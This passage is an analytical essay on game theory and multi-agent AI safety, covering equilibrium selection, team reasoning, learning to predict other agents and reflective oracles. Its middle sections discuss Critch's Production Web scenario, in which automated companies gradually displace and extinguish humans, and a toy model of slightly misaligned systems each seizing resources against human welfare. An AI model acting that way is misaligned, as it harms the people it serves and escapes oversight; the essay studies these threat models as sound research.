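### Choosing between equilibria

Even if the players somehow come to expect an equilibrium, they still face *equilibrium selection*, the problem of which one will occur when there are several. Repeated pricing games can have a great many equilibria (a result known as the folk theorem), but the problem also arises in the seemingly trivial game *Hi-Lo*. Each player picks High or Low. They get 2 each if both pick High, 1 each if both pick Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Kreps's game is another version of Hi-Lo.

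*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) reports that virtually everyone picks High in experiments and that High seems obviously rational. Yet the standard assumptions do not single it out. For each player, High is the better choice only if the other picks it with probability above 1/3. Both picking High is an equilibrium, and so is both picking Low. In a third equilibrium, each player assigns probability 1/3 to the other picking High, so both are indifferent, and one may pick High while the other picks Low. This can happen even when every two-player condition of Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem holds, because the theorem is about the players' conjectures, not their choices.

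A player with no idea what the other will do might assign each option a probability of 0.5, which makes High worth 1 and Low worth 0.5, and so choose High. Gold and Colman reject this argument because the other player can anticipate it and will then pick High for certain, which contradicts the 0.5. Their objection shows that players who expect each other to reason this way can't keep the 0.5 estimate, but High is still the better choice whenever the probability that the other player picks High is above 1/3.

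Harsanyi himself came to think something was missing. He and the economist Reinhard Selten proposed an extra axiom, that rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone whenever there is one. They admitted this was a stopgap, and Harsanyi later gave it up because of an argument Aumann made about another game, the stag hunt. In this game, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter does so with probability above 7/8. A promise to hunt stag would not help, because each hunter wants the other to hunt stag whatever it plans to do itself, and so would make the promise either way. A promise should be more useful in Hi-Lo, where a player who planned to pick Low would want the other to pick Low too.

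A rule that always favours the better equilibrium has a formal cost too. Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, proved that Nash equilibrium is the only solution concept that satisfies three conditions:

1. A player gives some probability to an action that is better than all its others whatever the other players do.
2. Adding a duplicate of an option makes no real difference.
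3. If players would use the same strategies in two games, they also use them when they must choose before a coin toss decides which game they are in.

Any rule that keeps some Nash equilibria and discards others breaks at least one of these conditions. A rule that satisfies them all therefore cannot discard the equilibrium in Hi-Lo where both players choose Low.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people coordinate on *focal points*, options that stand out for reasons not shown in the payoff table, such as their names or past experience. Bernheim retells Schelling's example of two people who must meet in New York without having arranged a place. Natives tend to go to Grand Central Station and tourists to the Empire State Building, so two natives usually meet, and so do two tourists. But if a native has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, no single place stands out.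 Bernheim regards what players find salient as a question of psychology, not rationality. Gold and Colman agree that salience may help explain what people do, but they deny that it gives a player a reason to pick High. An option that stands out is worth picking only if the other player will pick it, which was the original difficulty.

*Team reasoning* is a more radical addition. According to a handbook chapter by Gold, the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed it separately. A player normally asks what it should do, given what it wants and what it expects of the others. A team reasoner asks which combination of actions would be best for the group, and then does its part. In Hi-Lo the best combination is for both players to pick High, so two team reasoners will pick it if it is common knowledge that both reason this way.

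Caring about the other player's payoff would not be enough. Suppose each player gives weight $\lambda$ to its own payoff and $1-\lambda$ to the other's. In Hi-Lo the two payoffs are always equal, so if both pick High, each still gets $2\lambda+2(1-\lambda)=2$, and the other payoffs in the table don't change either. Team reasoning solves the problem because it treats the pair as the agent making the choice.

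It also has consequences for prices. In the one-round pricing table, the two sellers together earn 6 if both price high, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Two sellers who reasoned as a team would both price high, with no need for later rounds in which to punish undercutting. (Their customers are not on the team.)

### Whether the additions are anything more than beliefs

An individualist can accept nearly all of this, because conjectures, priors and expectations about what stands out are all beliefs, and decision theory already takes beliefs as inputs. The game theorists' work supports this reply. Bernheim derived rationalizability by applying ordinary axioms of choice under uncertainty to games. Aumann and Brandenburger presented their framework as a language for describing what players do and believe, not as advice on how to play.

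Team reasoning is harder to count as a belief. A seller who is confident that its rival will price high can earn 4 by undercutting, but a team reasoner prices high anyway. The individualist could attribute this choice to different preferences. If each seller cares about total profit, pricing high yields 6 and pricing low yields 4 when the rival prices high, and 4 and 2 when the rival prices low, so pricing high is dominant. The individualist can therefore explain high prices without accepting that groups can be agents. The same is true of Hi-Lo, where confidence that the other player will pick High is enough. Team reasoning is attractive because it explains both cases with one change, while the individualist needs a special preference in one and a special belief in the other.

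Identifying with a group is still an assumption beyond rationality. Bacharach treated it as a matter of how a player frames the problem, which is a psychological matter. Gold and Colman defend team reasoning as rational for players who already identify with a group, but see large and probably insuperable problems in showing that rationality requires anyone to do so.

In the file-format game, though, an individualist can explain any of the four outcomes afterwards by attributing suitable beliefs to the agents, but can predict the outcome only by finding out their beliefs beforehand. Equilibrium theory needs less information about the particular agents, but only because it assumes that their beliefs are consistent with one another.

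The remaining dispute is over whether we need a theory of why agents' beliefs match. One agent's belief that X is standard can't make the exchange work by itself, because the exchange also depends on what the other agent believes. The individualist can correctly answthat a list of each agent's beliefs shows whether they match, but the list doesn't explain why they do. A developer who wants two new agents to coordinate needs to know what would produce a match.

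Tests of single agents could settle part of this. A researcher could ask an agent, on its own, which format it would choose to match an unseen partner. If its answer were the same for every partner, testing two agents separately would be enough to predict whether they match. But the answer might depend on the partner, as Schelling's native and tourist suggest. A native who always goes to Grand Central Station to meet another native might go somewhere else to meet a tourist, so the test would also have to vary what the agent is told about its partner.

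## The view that collectives need models of their own

Two agents that expect different file formats will fail to exchange results, and examining either one alone would not reveal the problem. Proponents of the collective view start from cases like this and look for regularities in the group. The view's best-known statement in AI safety is Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A *robust agent-agnostic process* is one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps.

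His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, which makes the process robust. The people in front pick the route and the rest follow, but different people may be in front at different times, which makes the process agent-agnostic. Someone who wanted to keep one walker out of the restaurant might find it easier to persuade the whole group not to go.

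Critch suspected that aligning or shutting down a particular system or company would not stop some of the routes to human extinction through AI, and that doing so might even be harder than changing the structure around it. This is mainly a claim about whether to intervene on individual systems and companies or on the structure around them.

### The Production Web

He illustrated it with a story. Technology companies sell software that advises managers and then replaces them. Companies that automate less fall behind, so nearly all of them automate. The automated companies trade with one another faster than any human can follow, and eventually need nothing from outside their own network, the Production Web. People receive so many cheap goods that it is hard to show a court that anyone has suffered harm. By the time people realise that the companies are working against human survival, they depend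 on the companies too heavily to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

In a second version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the business, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. In a fourth, much faster version, software organisations that bargain in a digital currency are covering the Earth with factories by the second year.

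All four end the same way, which Critch attributed to competitive pressure. He described this pressure as a control loop, something like a thermostat, in which competition shrinks any company that produces more slowly than its rivals or forces it to change. Someone who knew about this loop could predict that machines would displace people without knowing whose job would go first. Critch did not want to treat the loop as an agent with its own aims because he thought that would cause more confusion than it was worth.

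He called descriptions of the agents and of the process "complementary abstractions" for intervening, and compared them to chemistry and biology as accounts of the human body. The first suggests giving each agent a strong preference against pushing humans aside, while the second suggests reducing competitive pressure and building ways for companies to cooperate. He thought both were valuable and arguably necessary.

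The stories don't show that the process is robust, since Critch chose how each one ends. Evidence of robustness would have to come from cases where the outcome stays the same when the agents change. Critch acknowledged that races can also improve standards, and that competition works differently across industries. The high prices in Lee's markets depended heavily on which model was selling, so they were not agent-agnostic.

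### Which decision goes wrong?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the story looked like ordinary misalignment, as Kosoy also thought. He asked Critch what decisions an aligned automated chief executive would make as its company stopped benefiting people. If it has handed control to a misaligned successor, he argued, the problem is misalignment. If it has to keep investing to survive, why can't it do that and still let its shareholders decide how to use the proceeds? He also asked why the chief executive wouldn't tell its board if every company was heading for disaster.

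Critch answered that the board gives the fatal instruction. At first the executive checks its plans with the board regularly, but this slows the company down, so the board tells the executive to skip more and more of the checks. Even if the executive warns that its decisions will drift away from what the board wants, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. On this account the problem is a failure to bargain, and more research on bargaining would help more than another researcher working on alignment.

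Christiano was not persuaded. He agreed that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining, but he saw a standard example of misalignment in a system that keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants. Another participant suggested that they might be picturing different checks. The executive is only slightly misaligned if a few people could correct it in a couple of days, but Christiano's description fits better if correcting it would take a large fraction of the effort that went into training it.

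They also disagreed about how strong the pressure is. Critch expected companies that only want more resources to beat companies that care about other things. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. Suppose the average saver puts aside 99% of income, while one group saves 95% and spends the rest on human welfare. He estimated that the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, the loss is smaller still, because the group keeps

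$$\frac{10{,}000^{\,0.95/0.99}}{10{,}000}\approx 0.69$$

of its original share. So competition alone seems too weak to force the ending, unless caring about people costs much more than Christiano assumed. Critch's answer was that people seeking influence would often find it easiest to invest in the ruthless companies or copy them. Christiano wanted to know why those companies would be ahead to begin with.

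Later experiments have not settled this. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites studies in which teams of safety-trained agents did worse on ethical criteria than single agents, but concedes that no such study established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Christiano could therefore say that the agents already had the flaws that appeared in the teams.

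### When nearly aligned is not enough

Critch also argued that alignment should be treated as a matter of degree, and that rounding a number close to 1 up to 1 is dangerous because $1^{1{,}000{,}000}$ is 1, but $0.9999^{1{,}000{,}000}$ is about $4\times10^{-44}$. He offered this as a warning about rounding and didn't develop it into a model of AI systems. If it were used as one, the second figure would be the chance that a million systems all behave well when each has a 0.9999 chance of doing so and they fail independently.

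Independence is doubtful, because many of the systems might be copies of one model and share its faults. The calculation changes a great deal if copies fail together:

| How a million systems fail | Chance that none fails | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | about $4\times10^{-44}$ | 100 |
| In ten equal groups, each failing as a whole | 0.999 | 100 |
| All together | 0.9999 | 100 |

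Shared faults make failures much less likely, but much larger when they occur. Systems can also influence each other. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that conformity can push populations of individually aligned agents into lasting misaligned states, so one failure may make the next more likely.

The calculation also matters only if a single failure is enough to ruin everything. If harm required three independent systems to fail on the same task, the chance per task would be $10^{-12}$, and the total risk over a million tasks would be about one in a million. Whether one failure spreads or another system catches it depends on how the systems are connected, which is the kind of fact Critch wanted people to study.

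Degrees of alignment need not be probabilities at all. Someone in the same discussion imagined systems whose goals are nine-tenths human values and one-tenth control of resources. Suppose there are ten of them, and human welfare stands at 10. (The numbers are invented.) Any system can seize resources worth 10 to itself, at a cost of 1 to human welfare. Seizing them changes its utility by

$$0.1\times 10-0.9\times 1=0.1$$

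so all ten do it, and welfare falls to 0. Each system ends up with a utility of 1, when it would have had 9 if all had held back.

Here Critch is right that slightly misaligned systems can produce a disaster none of them wants, and that a binding agreement would prevent it. But Christiano's remedy would also work. If each system put a weight of 0.95 on human values, it would gain 0.5 and lose 0.95 by seizing the resources, so none would do it. Expected utility explains both results without a theory of the group, though Critch and Christiano could still disagree about which remedy is easier to achieve.

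### Half-way explanations

Philosophers of social science had a similar argument in the 1950s. J.W.N. Watkins distinguished *half-way* explanations, which explain one large-scale fact by another (such as inflation by full employment), from *rock-bottom* explanations, which deduce a large-scale fact from the dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations of individuals. Watkins, an individualist, thought half-way explanations were unfinished, but not false or meaningless.

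Group-level explanations can be real discoveries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of violent crime in the United States, which fell sharply in the 1990s. New York and San Francisco had very different policing but saw similar falls, which is evidence against policing as the cause. If criminologists showed that the cause was a decline in the number of young men, we would have learned something important without knowing what any criminal was thinking, and learning their thoughts might add little.

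Competitive pressure may be a rock-bottom explanation of the Production Web by Watkins's own standard, although it looks like a half-way one. In a passage that Lukes (1968) quotes in full in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, Watkins allowed the individuals in a rock-bottom explanation to be anonymous and have only typical dispositions. "Any company that falls behind will automate to survive" describes such a disposition. An explanation can therefore be both agent-agnostic and individualist.

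Lukes attacked the doctrine by asking what counts as a fact about an individual. Some of these facts, such as a person's brain state, involve no institution, while others, such as cashing a cheque, involve a bank. If explanations may use only the first kind, they exclude most of what social scientists and everyone else normally accept as explanation. If they may also use the second kind, he thought, then insisting on individuals is "a futile linguistic purism", because describing what the customer does already refers to the bank.

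The individualist view of AI agents has the same difficulty, because it treats facts such as the number of sellers and what they can see as part of an agent's environment. Someone who holds the collective view would call these facts the structure of the market. So part of the disagreement is about how to classify these facts. The rest is about whether a market-level regularity holds for many kinds of agent, which only experiments that vary the agents can show.

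### Outcomes that only a simulation can reveal

The other philosophical support is *weak emergence*. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines the term for systems whose parts change according to a rule. A large-scale state of such a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, meaning by applying the rule step by step. Chance events count as outside conditions, so the definition also covers systems with randomness, such as LLM agents.

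Bedau's simplest example is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a step earlier. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours were alive, and otherwise dies. One starting pattern, the R pentomino, has five living cells. It spreads irregularly and throws off smaller patterns that travel across the grid. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps. There is no general method for determining, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle.

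People can still discover laws about such a system. For example, they can run many random grids and measure how often a *glider*, a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally, soon appears. Bedau pointed out that people can generally find such laws only by observation, even though the rule for single cells produces every glider.

The prices that LLM sellers reach may also be weakly emergent, although it would be hard to prove that no shortcut exists. The outcome of one round of the two-price game is not weakly emergent, because two lines of algebra give it. When an outcome can be found only by simulation, the agents' rules still determine it, but nobody can deduce it from general principles. This is a good reason to run groups of agents and look for regularities, but a weaker reason to want a separate theory, because the simulation uses only the rules that individual agents follow. Anyone who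 had measured how a single agent responds to everything it might see could, in principle, simulate the group from that.

Weak emergence is also hard to reconcile with Critch's argument. He claimed that the final outcome can be predicted without the details, whereas predicting a weakly emergent outcome requires all of them. But Bedau observed that a simulation can contain so much accidental detail that it hides a simpler large-scale explanation, one that would also hold for systems with other starting conditions and other rules. Such an explanation, if it exists, would be the kind Critch was looking for.

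According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, some critics think weak emergence describes the limits of our knowledge rather than a feature of the world. Bedau replied that even a being with unlimited calculating power would have to simulate the system. The critics' objection hardly matters to someone forecasting a market, since forecasting depends on what people can know and calculate.

### Growing collective behaviour in experiments

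Several papers from 2026 restate the collective view for LLM agents. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* concludes that researchers cannot reliably infer collective behaviour from individual agents alone. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* describes the beginnings of a hierarchy among agents that nobody had trained to dominate, and attributes it to their interaction. It compares this to rational individuals producing an irrational result together, but the standard example of that is the prisoner's dilemma, which individual incentives fully explain.

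In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) propose that safety researchers study the points at which one agent's output becomes another's input: who can address whom, what each agent sees, who moves first and what they remember. Researchers would pick a collective risk, guess which local rules would produce it and build a small population of agents with those rules. They would then see whether the risk appears, test ways to prevent it and compare the results with real systems. Pierucci and colleagues say an explanation should give rules that generate the pattern, identify the process responsible and be supported by evidence from real use.

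They applied this to herding, where agents converge on the same choices because of what others chose. LLM agents browsed a feed of 48 news items, reshuffled for every visit, and decided which to endorse. The researchers varied whether agents could see earlier endorsements. Agents chose almost entirely from the first few positions, so even popular items far down the feed got almost no endorsements. Within the first few positions, a visible endorsement made an item more attractive, but further endorsements had no systematic effect.

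Pierucci and colleagues point out that an attacker who controlled the ranking could steer the whole population. That seems right, but a single agent reading alone could reveal the main effect, a preference for the top of the feed. Because the order changed every time, that preference alone would spread attention over different items. It would produce a herd only if the platform showed every agent the same ranking. The experiment therefore supports intervening on the structure more strongly than it supports the claim that tests of one agent miss what matters.

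The manifesto endorses a form of methodological individualism, in which outcomes result from agents following local rules in particular situations. But it denies that explanation must reduce everything to individuals, because rules and networks are also causes. Many individualists could accept both statements. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) similarly defends studying separate design factors against critics who think this neglects the whole, and compares it to studying genes to understand life. Neither position is a mathematical theory of groups.

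### Agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, has asked for such a theory. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), he considers agents made up of other agents, such as a company made up of departments, which are made up of people. He counts a group as an agent when attributing beliefs and goals to it helps predict its behaviour. He argues that a good theory would describe the group and its members with the same kind of mathematical object, one that can represent goals and beliefs. It would also cover conflict between levels, such as a company gaining power in ways that harm its employees. He hoped for a theory as simple and useful as game theory, and said he knew of nothing adequate.

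The question matters for safety because several simple AI systems might accidentally form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has, as *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) warns.

In response to Kulveit, Kosoy sketched a small model in which agents have intentions but their group has none, and called it extremely simplistic. A choice counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best option. Suppose two agents each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both toss. The first agent's choice can be intentional if it wants to match the second and believes that the second will foresee a definite choice and do the opposite. Heads and tails are then worth 0 and tossing is worth 0.5. The same can be true of the second agent. But the pair's joint choice cannot be intentional, because two coin tosses make all four results equally likely.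 Whatever value the pair gave to those results, choosing the best one directly would be at least as good, so tossing both coins is never the single best option.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) present a more developed theory in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes the agent favours more. The utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability. To combine agents into one, they multiply the members' probabilities for each outcome, each raised to a power that reflects the member's weight, and rescale the results to add up to 1. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

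Here is an example with three outcomes and equal weights:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Second agent | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| The two combined | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each agent's expected utility rises from about −0.54 to −0.51, because combining their probabilities shifts probability towards the outcome they both favour. Lee and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever there are at least three outcomes. With two, the combined probability always falls between the agents' own, so if two agents disagree, at least one must end up worse off. Simply averaging the probabilities can never benefit some agents without harming others, however many outcomes there are. For some sets of agents, no choice of weights makes all of them better off.

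This meets Kulveit's first requirement, because the group and its members are the same kind of object, and it can describe some conflicts between them. But Lee and colleagues built it for the parts of a single neural network at a single moment. It takes the members' weights as given and does not represent repeated moves or one agent's guesses about what another will do, so it cannot yet predict what price two sellers will reach.

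## Whether rational agents can learn to predict one another

Two agents that keep picking different file formats could try again. Rationality alone doesn't determine what each expects the other to pick, but if they play many rounds and watch each other, experience might make their expectations match. The extra assumptions of the game-theoretic view would then follow from repeated play and wouldn't have to be made separately.

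In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) considered players who repeat a game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs and starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the strategies the others might be following. It updates these by Bayes' rule after every round and maximises its expected payoff. A prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives a positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually following. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's prior contains a grain of truth, the players learn to forecast one another, and their play comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Unlike the players in Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem, they need not know each other's payoffs, or even that the others are rational.

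To see why a grain is enough, suppose a seller's prior gives probability $\alpha$ to its rival's true strategy. The probability that the prior gives to any record of the rival's moves is then at least $\alpha$ times the probability of that record under the true strategy. Taking logarithms and splitting the record into rounds gives

$$\sum_{t}\ln\frac{\text{true probability of the move in round } t}{\text{forecast probability of that move}}\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

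The left side measures the total forecasting error, which stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the limit is about 4.6. With two prices to choose from, each round in which the forecast is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02 on average, so the seller can expect no more than about 230 such rounds. After that, the seller is replying to a nearly correct forecast. When every player does so, they are close to equilibrium.

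For example, suppose each seller in the pricing table believes that its rival will price high until some round, or until someone undercuts it, and price low from then on. The seller doesn't know which round, and thinks it may never come. Its best reply is a strategy of the same kind: price high until the risk of being undercut becomes too great, then price low. Each seller therefore does something its rival had thought possible. Eventually they either both price high forever or both price low forever, depending on their priors.

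So learning can lead the sellers to an equilibrium, but it doesn't determine which one. Repeated pricing games have a great many equilibria, so most of the question remains open. The sellers may also stay wrong about things they never observe. If both always charge high prices, neither learns how the other would have responded to being undercut.

### Why the grain of truth is hard to supply

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the pricing example no longer works if the sellers also think that a rival might copy their last move. The best reply is then no longer one of the strategies they consider possible.

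In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997), the economist John Nachbar proved that in many repeated games, players with reasonably open-minded beliefs will each choose a strategy that the other was certain they would not play.

One of his examples fits the file-format game. Suppose each agent thinks the other will always pick X, always pick Y, or toss a coin every round, and gives each of these some probability. Each agent would learn to predict another that did any of the three. But an agent that is learning will do none of them, because it will pick a format in the first round and then switch to whatever the other agent picked.

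Suppose one agent starts with X and the other with Y. In the second round they swap and mismatch again. Each has now seen the other pick both formats, which rules out "always X" and "always Y", so each is certain that the other is tossing a coin. Against a coin-tosser neither choice is better, so both agents may as well repeat their last choice. They can go on mismatching forever, each still believing that the other is tossing a coin, even though the other makes the same choice from then on.

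Adding the switching strategy to the list doesn't help, because the best reply to the longer list is more complicated still. Nachbar proved this for any *neutral* list, which is roughly one that does not depend on the payoffs, treats both players alike, and includes trivial variants of its members, such as the same program with X and Y swapped. For any strategy on the list that involves no coin-tossing, the list also contains one that picks the opposite format in every round. An agent that could learn to predict that opponent would foresee the next mismatch and do something else, so the original strategy is not a best reply for an agent that can learn to predict everything on the list.

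The theorem covers matching games like this one, however patient the players are, but not the prisoner's dilemma, where pricing low is dominant in each round. Nachbar's *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003) extended the result to a more general kind of open-mindedness.

Nachbar claimed only that failure is possible, not that it is likely. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, also avoided part of the theorem by requiring that players be able to learn only the strategies that would be optimal to play, rather than every strategy on the list. With this weaker requirement, rational players can learn to reach equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games. So two agents with suitable priors could learn to share a file format, but we would still have to explain why they have those priors, which is much of the problem that learning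 was supposed to solve.

### Matching pennies with private payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, showed that in certain games no prior or learning method, Bayesian or not, will always let rational agents learn to predict one another.

In matching pennies, players A and B each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match and B wins if they differ. Foster and Young made the prizes slightly uncertain. A win is worth about 1 and a loss about −1, but the exact value of each outcome comes from a random draw over a continuous range, made once before play begins. Each player knows only its own values. Suppose B's turn out like this:

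| | A shows heads | A shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| B shows heads | −1.00 | 1.04 |
| B shows tails | 0.99 | −0.97 |

If B thinks A will show heads with probability $p$, its two options are worth the same only when

$$-1.00\,p+1.04\,(1-p)=0.99\,p-0.97\,(1-p)$$

which gives $p=0.5025$. For any lower forecast B strictly prefers heads, and for any higher one it strictly prefers tails. A strict maximiser who cares only about the current round will randomise only if its forecast is exactly 0.5025.

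B's forecast can depend only on its initial beliefs and the moves so far, because B's own prizes give it no information about A. After ten rounds there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible records of play, and so at most that many possible forecasts. Even for an endless game, all the possible forecasts would fit in a single numbered list. The critical value came from a continuous draw, so the probability that it is on the list is zero. B therefore never randomises, and by the same argument neither does A.

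But each round has a loser. The loser picked the better option given its forecast, so it must have given a probability of no more than about one half to the move its opponent was certain to make. So in every round, at least one player's forecast is off by about a half or more.

The economist James Jordan had used this kind of argument for short-sighted players. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever rule they use to learn from observed moves. If the uncertainty about the prizes is small, with probability 1 the average squared error of at least one player's forecasts does not shrink to zero, and play does not come close to Nash equilibrium.

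The result depends heavily on strict maximisation. If A and B both toss fair coins and expect each other to, their forecasts are perfect. B then earns 0.015 a round, only 0.005 less than the 0.02 it could earn by always showing heads. Players who tolerate such small losses could therefore predict each other very well, and language-model agents usually choose their words partly at random. This makes the theorem weak evidence that such agents will fail to anticipate one another in practice. It is much stronger evidence against deriving mutual prediction from rationality, because that derivation assumes the strict maximisers that Foster and Young studied.

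### Agents that can ask about each other

Computer scientists have since constructed agents that meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition. If each of two programs predicts the other by running it, each simulation contains another and neither program ever finishes.

In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way to avoid this. A *reflective oracle* is a hypothetical device that any program can ask whether a given program, on a given input, will output 1 with probability above some number. The program in question may itself use the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above that number and no if it is below. If the two are exactly equal, it may answer at random. (It also has some freedom when a program might run forever.)

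Letting the oracle answer at random prevents self-reference from causing a contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. Either definite answer would be false. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability $r$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-r$. If $1-r$ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, which would make $1-r$ zero. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, which would make it one. So $r$ must be 1/2. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle may answer at random.

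An agent playing matching pennies can ask the oracle which of its moves is worth more. When the moves are worth the same, the oracle's random answer determines which one the agent plays. This randomness also keeps the opponent indifferent between its own moves.

Leike and colleagues considered all the strategies that a program with access to such an oracle can carry out. These include every strategy an ordinary program can carry out, as well as the best replies of Bayesian agents whose priors cover all these strategies. Each agent can therefore give positive probability to what the others will actually do, even if the others are reasoning about that agent in the same way. Until then, researchers had found a grain of truth only in small examples like the one with the two sellers.

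A grain of truth is not enough when the agents don't know what game they are playing. An agent might start out nearly certain that departing from some routine would end all future reward, and therefore never try anything else. In one example from the 2016 paper, two such agents play matching pennies. The one that wins on a match repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. Each could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but neither departs from its routine.

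The remedy was *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes it experiment more than an ordinary Bayesian agent. Leike and colleagues proved that such agents approach Nash equilibrium in any game that a program can represent, even if they start without knowing that other agents exist. But Thompson sampling departs from expected utility maximization, since the agent sometimes takes actions that are inferior according to its own beliefs. In unknown games, then, equilibrium follows from a rule that an individual agent can use, but not from the standard theory of rational choice.

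The 2016 paper also said that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied directly to its Bayesian agents when they know the game. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, supplied the missing proof for known repeated games, and showed that the agents need not know that the others are Bayesian. For unknown games they gave fuller proofs of the earlier result. (They also studied an agent that has to predict its own choices, which is related to a different notion, embedded equilibrium, that depends on the agent's decision theory.)

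These results are compatible with the impossibility theorems because they rest on different assumptions. Nachbar assumed that any list containing a random strategy also contains a deterministic one that it might produce, which is not always true of strategies that use the oracle. Foster and Young drew payoffs from a continuous range, while the newer results allow only payoffs that a program can compute. For those payoffs, the oracle's answers can adjust the agents' forecasts until two moves are worth exactly the same.

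The construction makes one strong assumption, that all the agents use the same oracle. When several sets of mutual expectations would be consistent, the shared oracle selects one. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for real players, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. The oracle plays much the same role as the common prior in Aumann's work. An agent's rationality does not guarantee that the others share its oracle, so the result seems to favour the game-theoretic view.

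### Limits on computing and learning an equilibrium

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the right answer. A real agent could stop the program at any time and use its latest guess, but it would have no way to tell how close that guess was.

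The program that Leike and colleagues describe is also far too slow to use in a deployed agent. It searches through tables of possible answers, adding questions and precision as it goes. By the time it covers ten questions, each answer is a probability in steps of 1/1,024, so there are $1{,}025^{10}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible tables. The search need not visit all of them, but it would soon become impractical. The result still establishes that mutually consistent beliefs are possible for a very wide range of strategies.

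Agents that know everyone's payoffs could try to calculate an equilibrium instead. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-complete* in general, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved the same for games with only two players. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, because following a path from a known starting point must eventually lead to another end, though the path may be exponentially long. A PPAD-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so a fast way to find Nash equilibria in all games would also solve the others quickly. The proofs compare the problems' difficulty without assuming anything about how long any of them takes to solve.

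The difficulty of computing Nash equilibria matters for learning because running a group of agents is itself a computation. If efficient agents always reached a Nash equilibrium quickly, one could find equilibria quickly by simulating them. So unless every problem in PPAD has a fast solution, no efficient way of learning always reaches a Nash equilibrium quickly. Equilibria are still easy to compute in some games, including all two-player games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, such as matching pennies. Correlated equilibria are also easy to compute when the game is written out as a table.

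Many ways of learning would fail in some games even with unlimited time. In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied *uncoupled* learning, in which each player adjusts its strategy using its own payoffs and what it sees the others do, but not the others' payoffs. Most learning software works this way, including pricing algorithms that have data only on their own profits. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule in a broad class of smooth, deterministic rules leads to Nash equilibrium in every game.

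Twenty years later, Jason Milionis, Papadimitriou and two colleagues proved that letting players use each other's payoffs would not be enough. For some games, no deterministic rule that turns the players' current strategies into their next ones reaches Nash equilibrium from every starting point. Those games are special cases, and a small change in their payoffs could remove the obstacle. But if the goal is only to get within a small enough margin of equilibrium, every such rule also fails on some games where slightly changing the payoffs doesn't help.

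These theorems weaken the case for using Nash equilibrium to predict what learning agents will do. But a deterministic rule for each agent and a starting point still fix every later move, whether or not play ever converges.

### What an observer can predict

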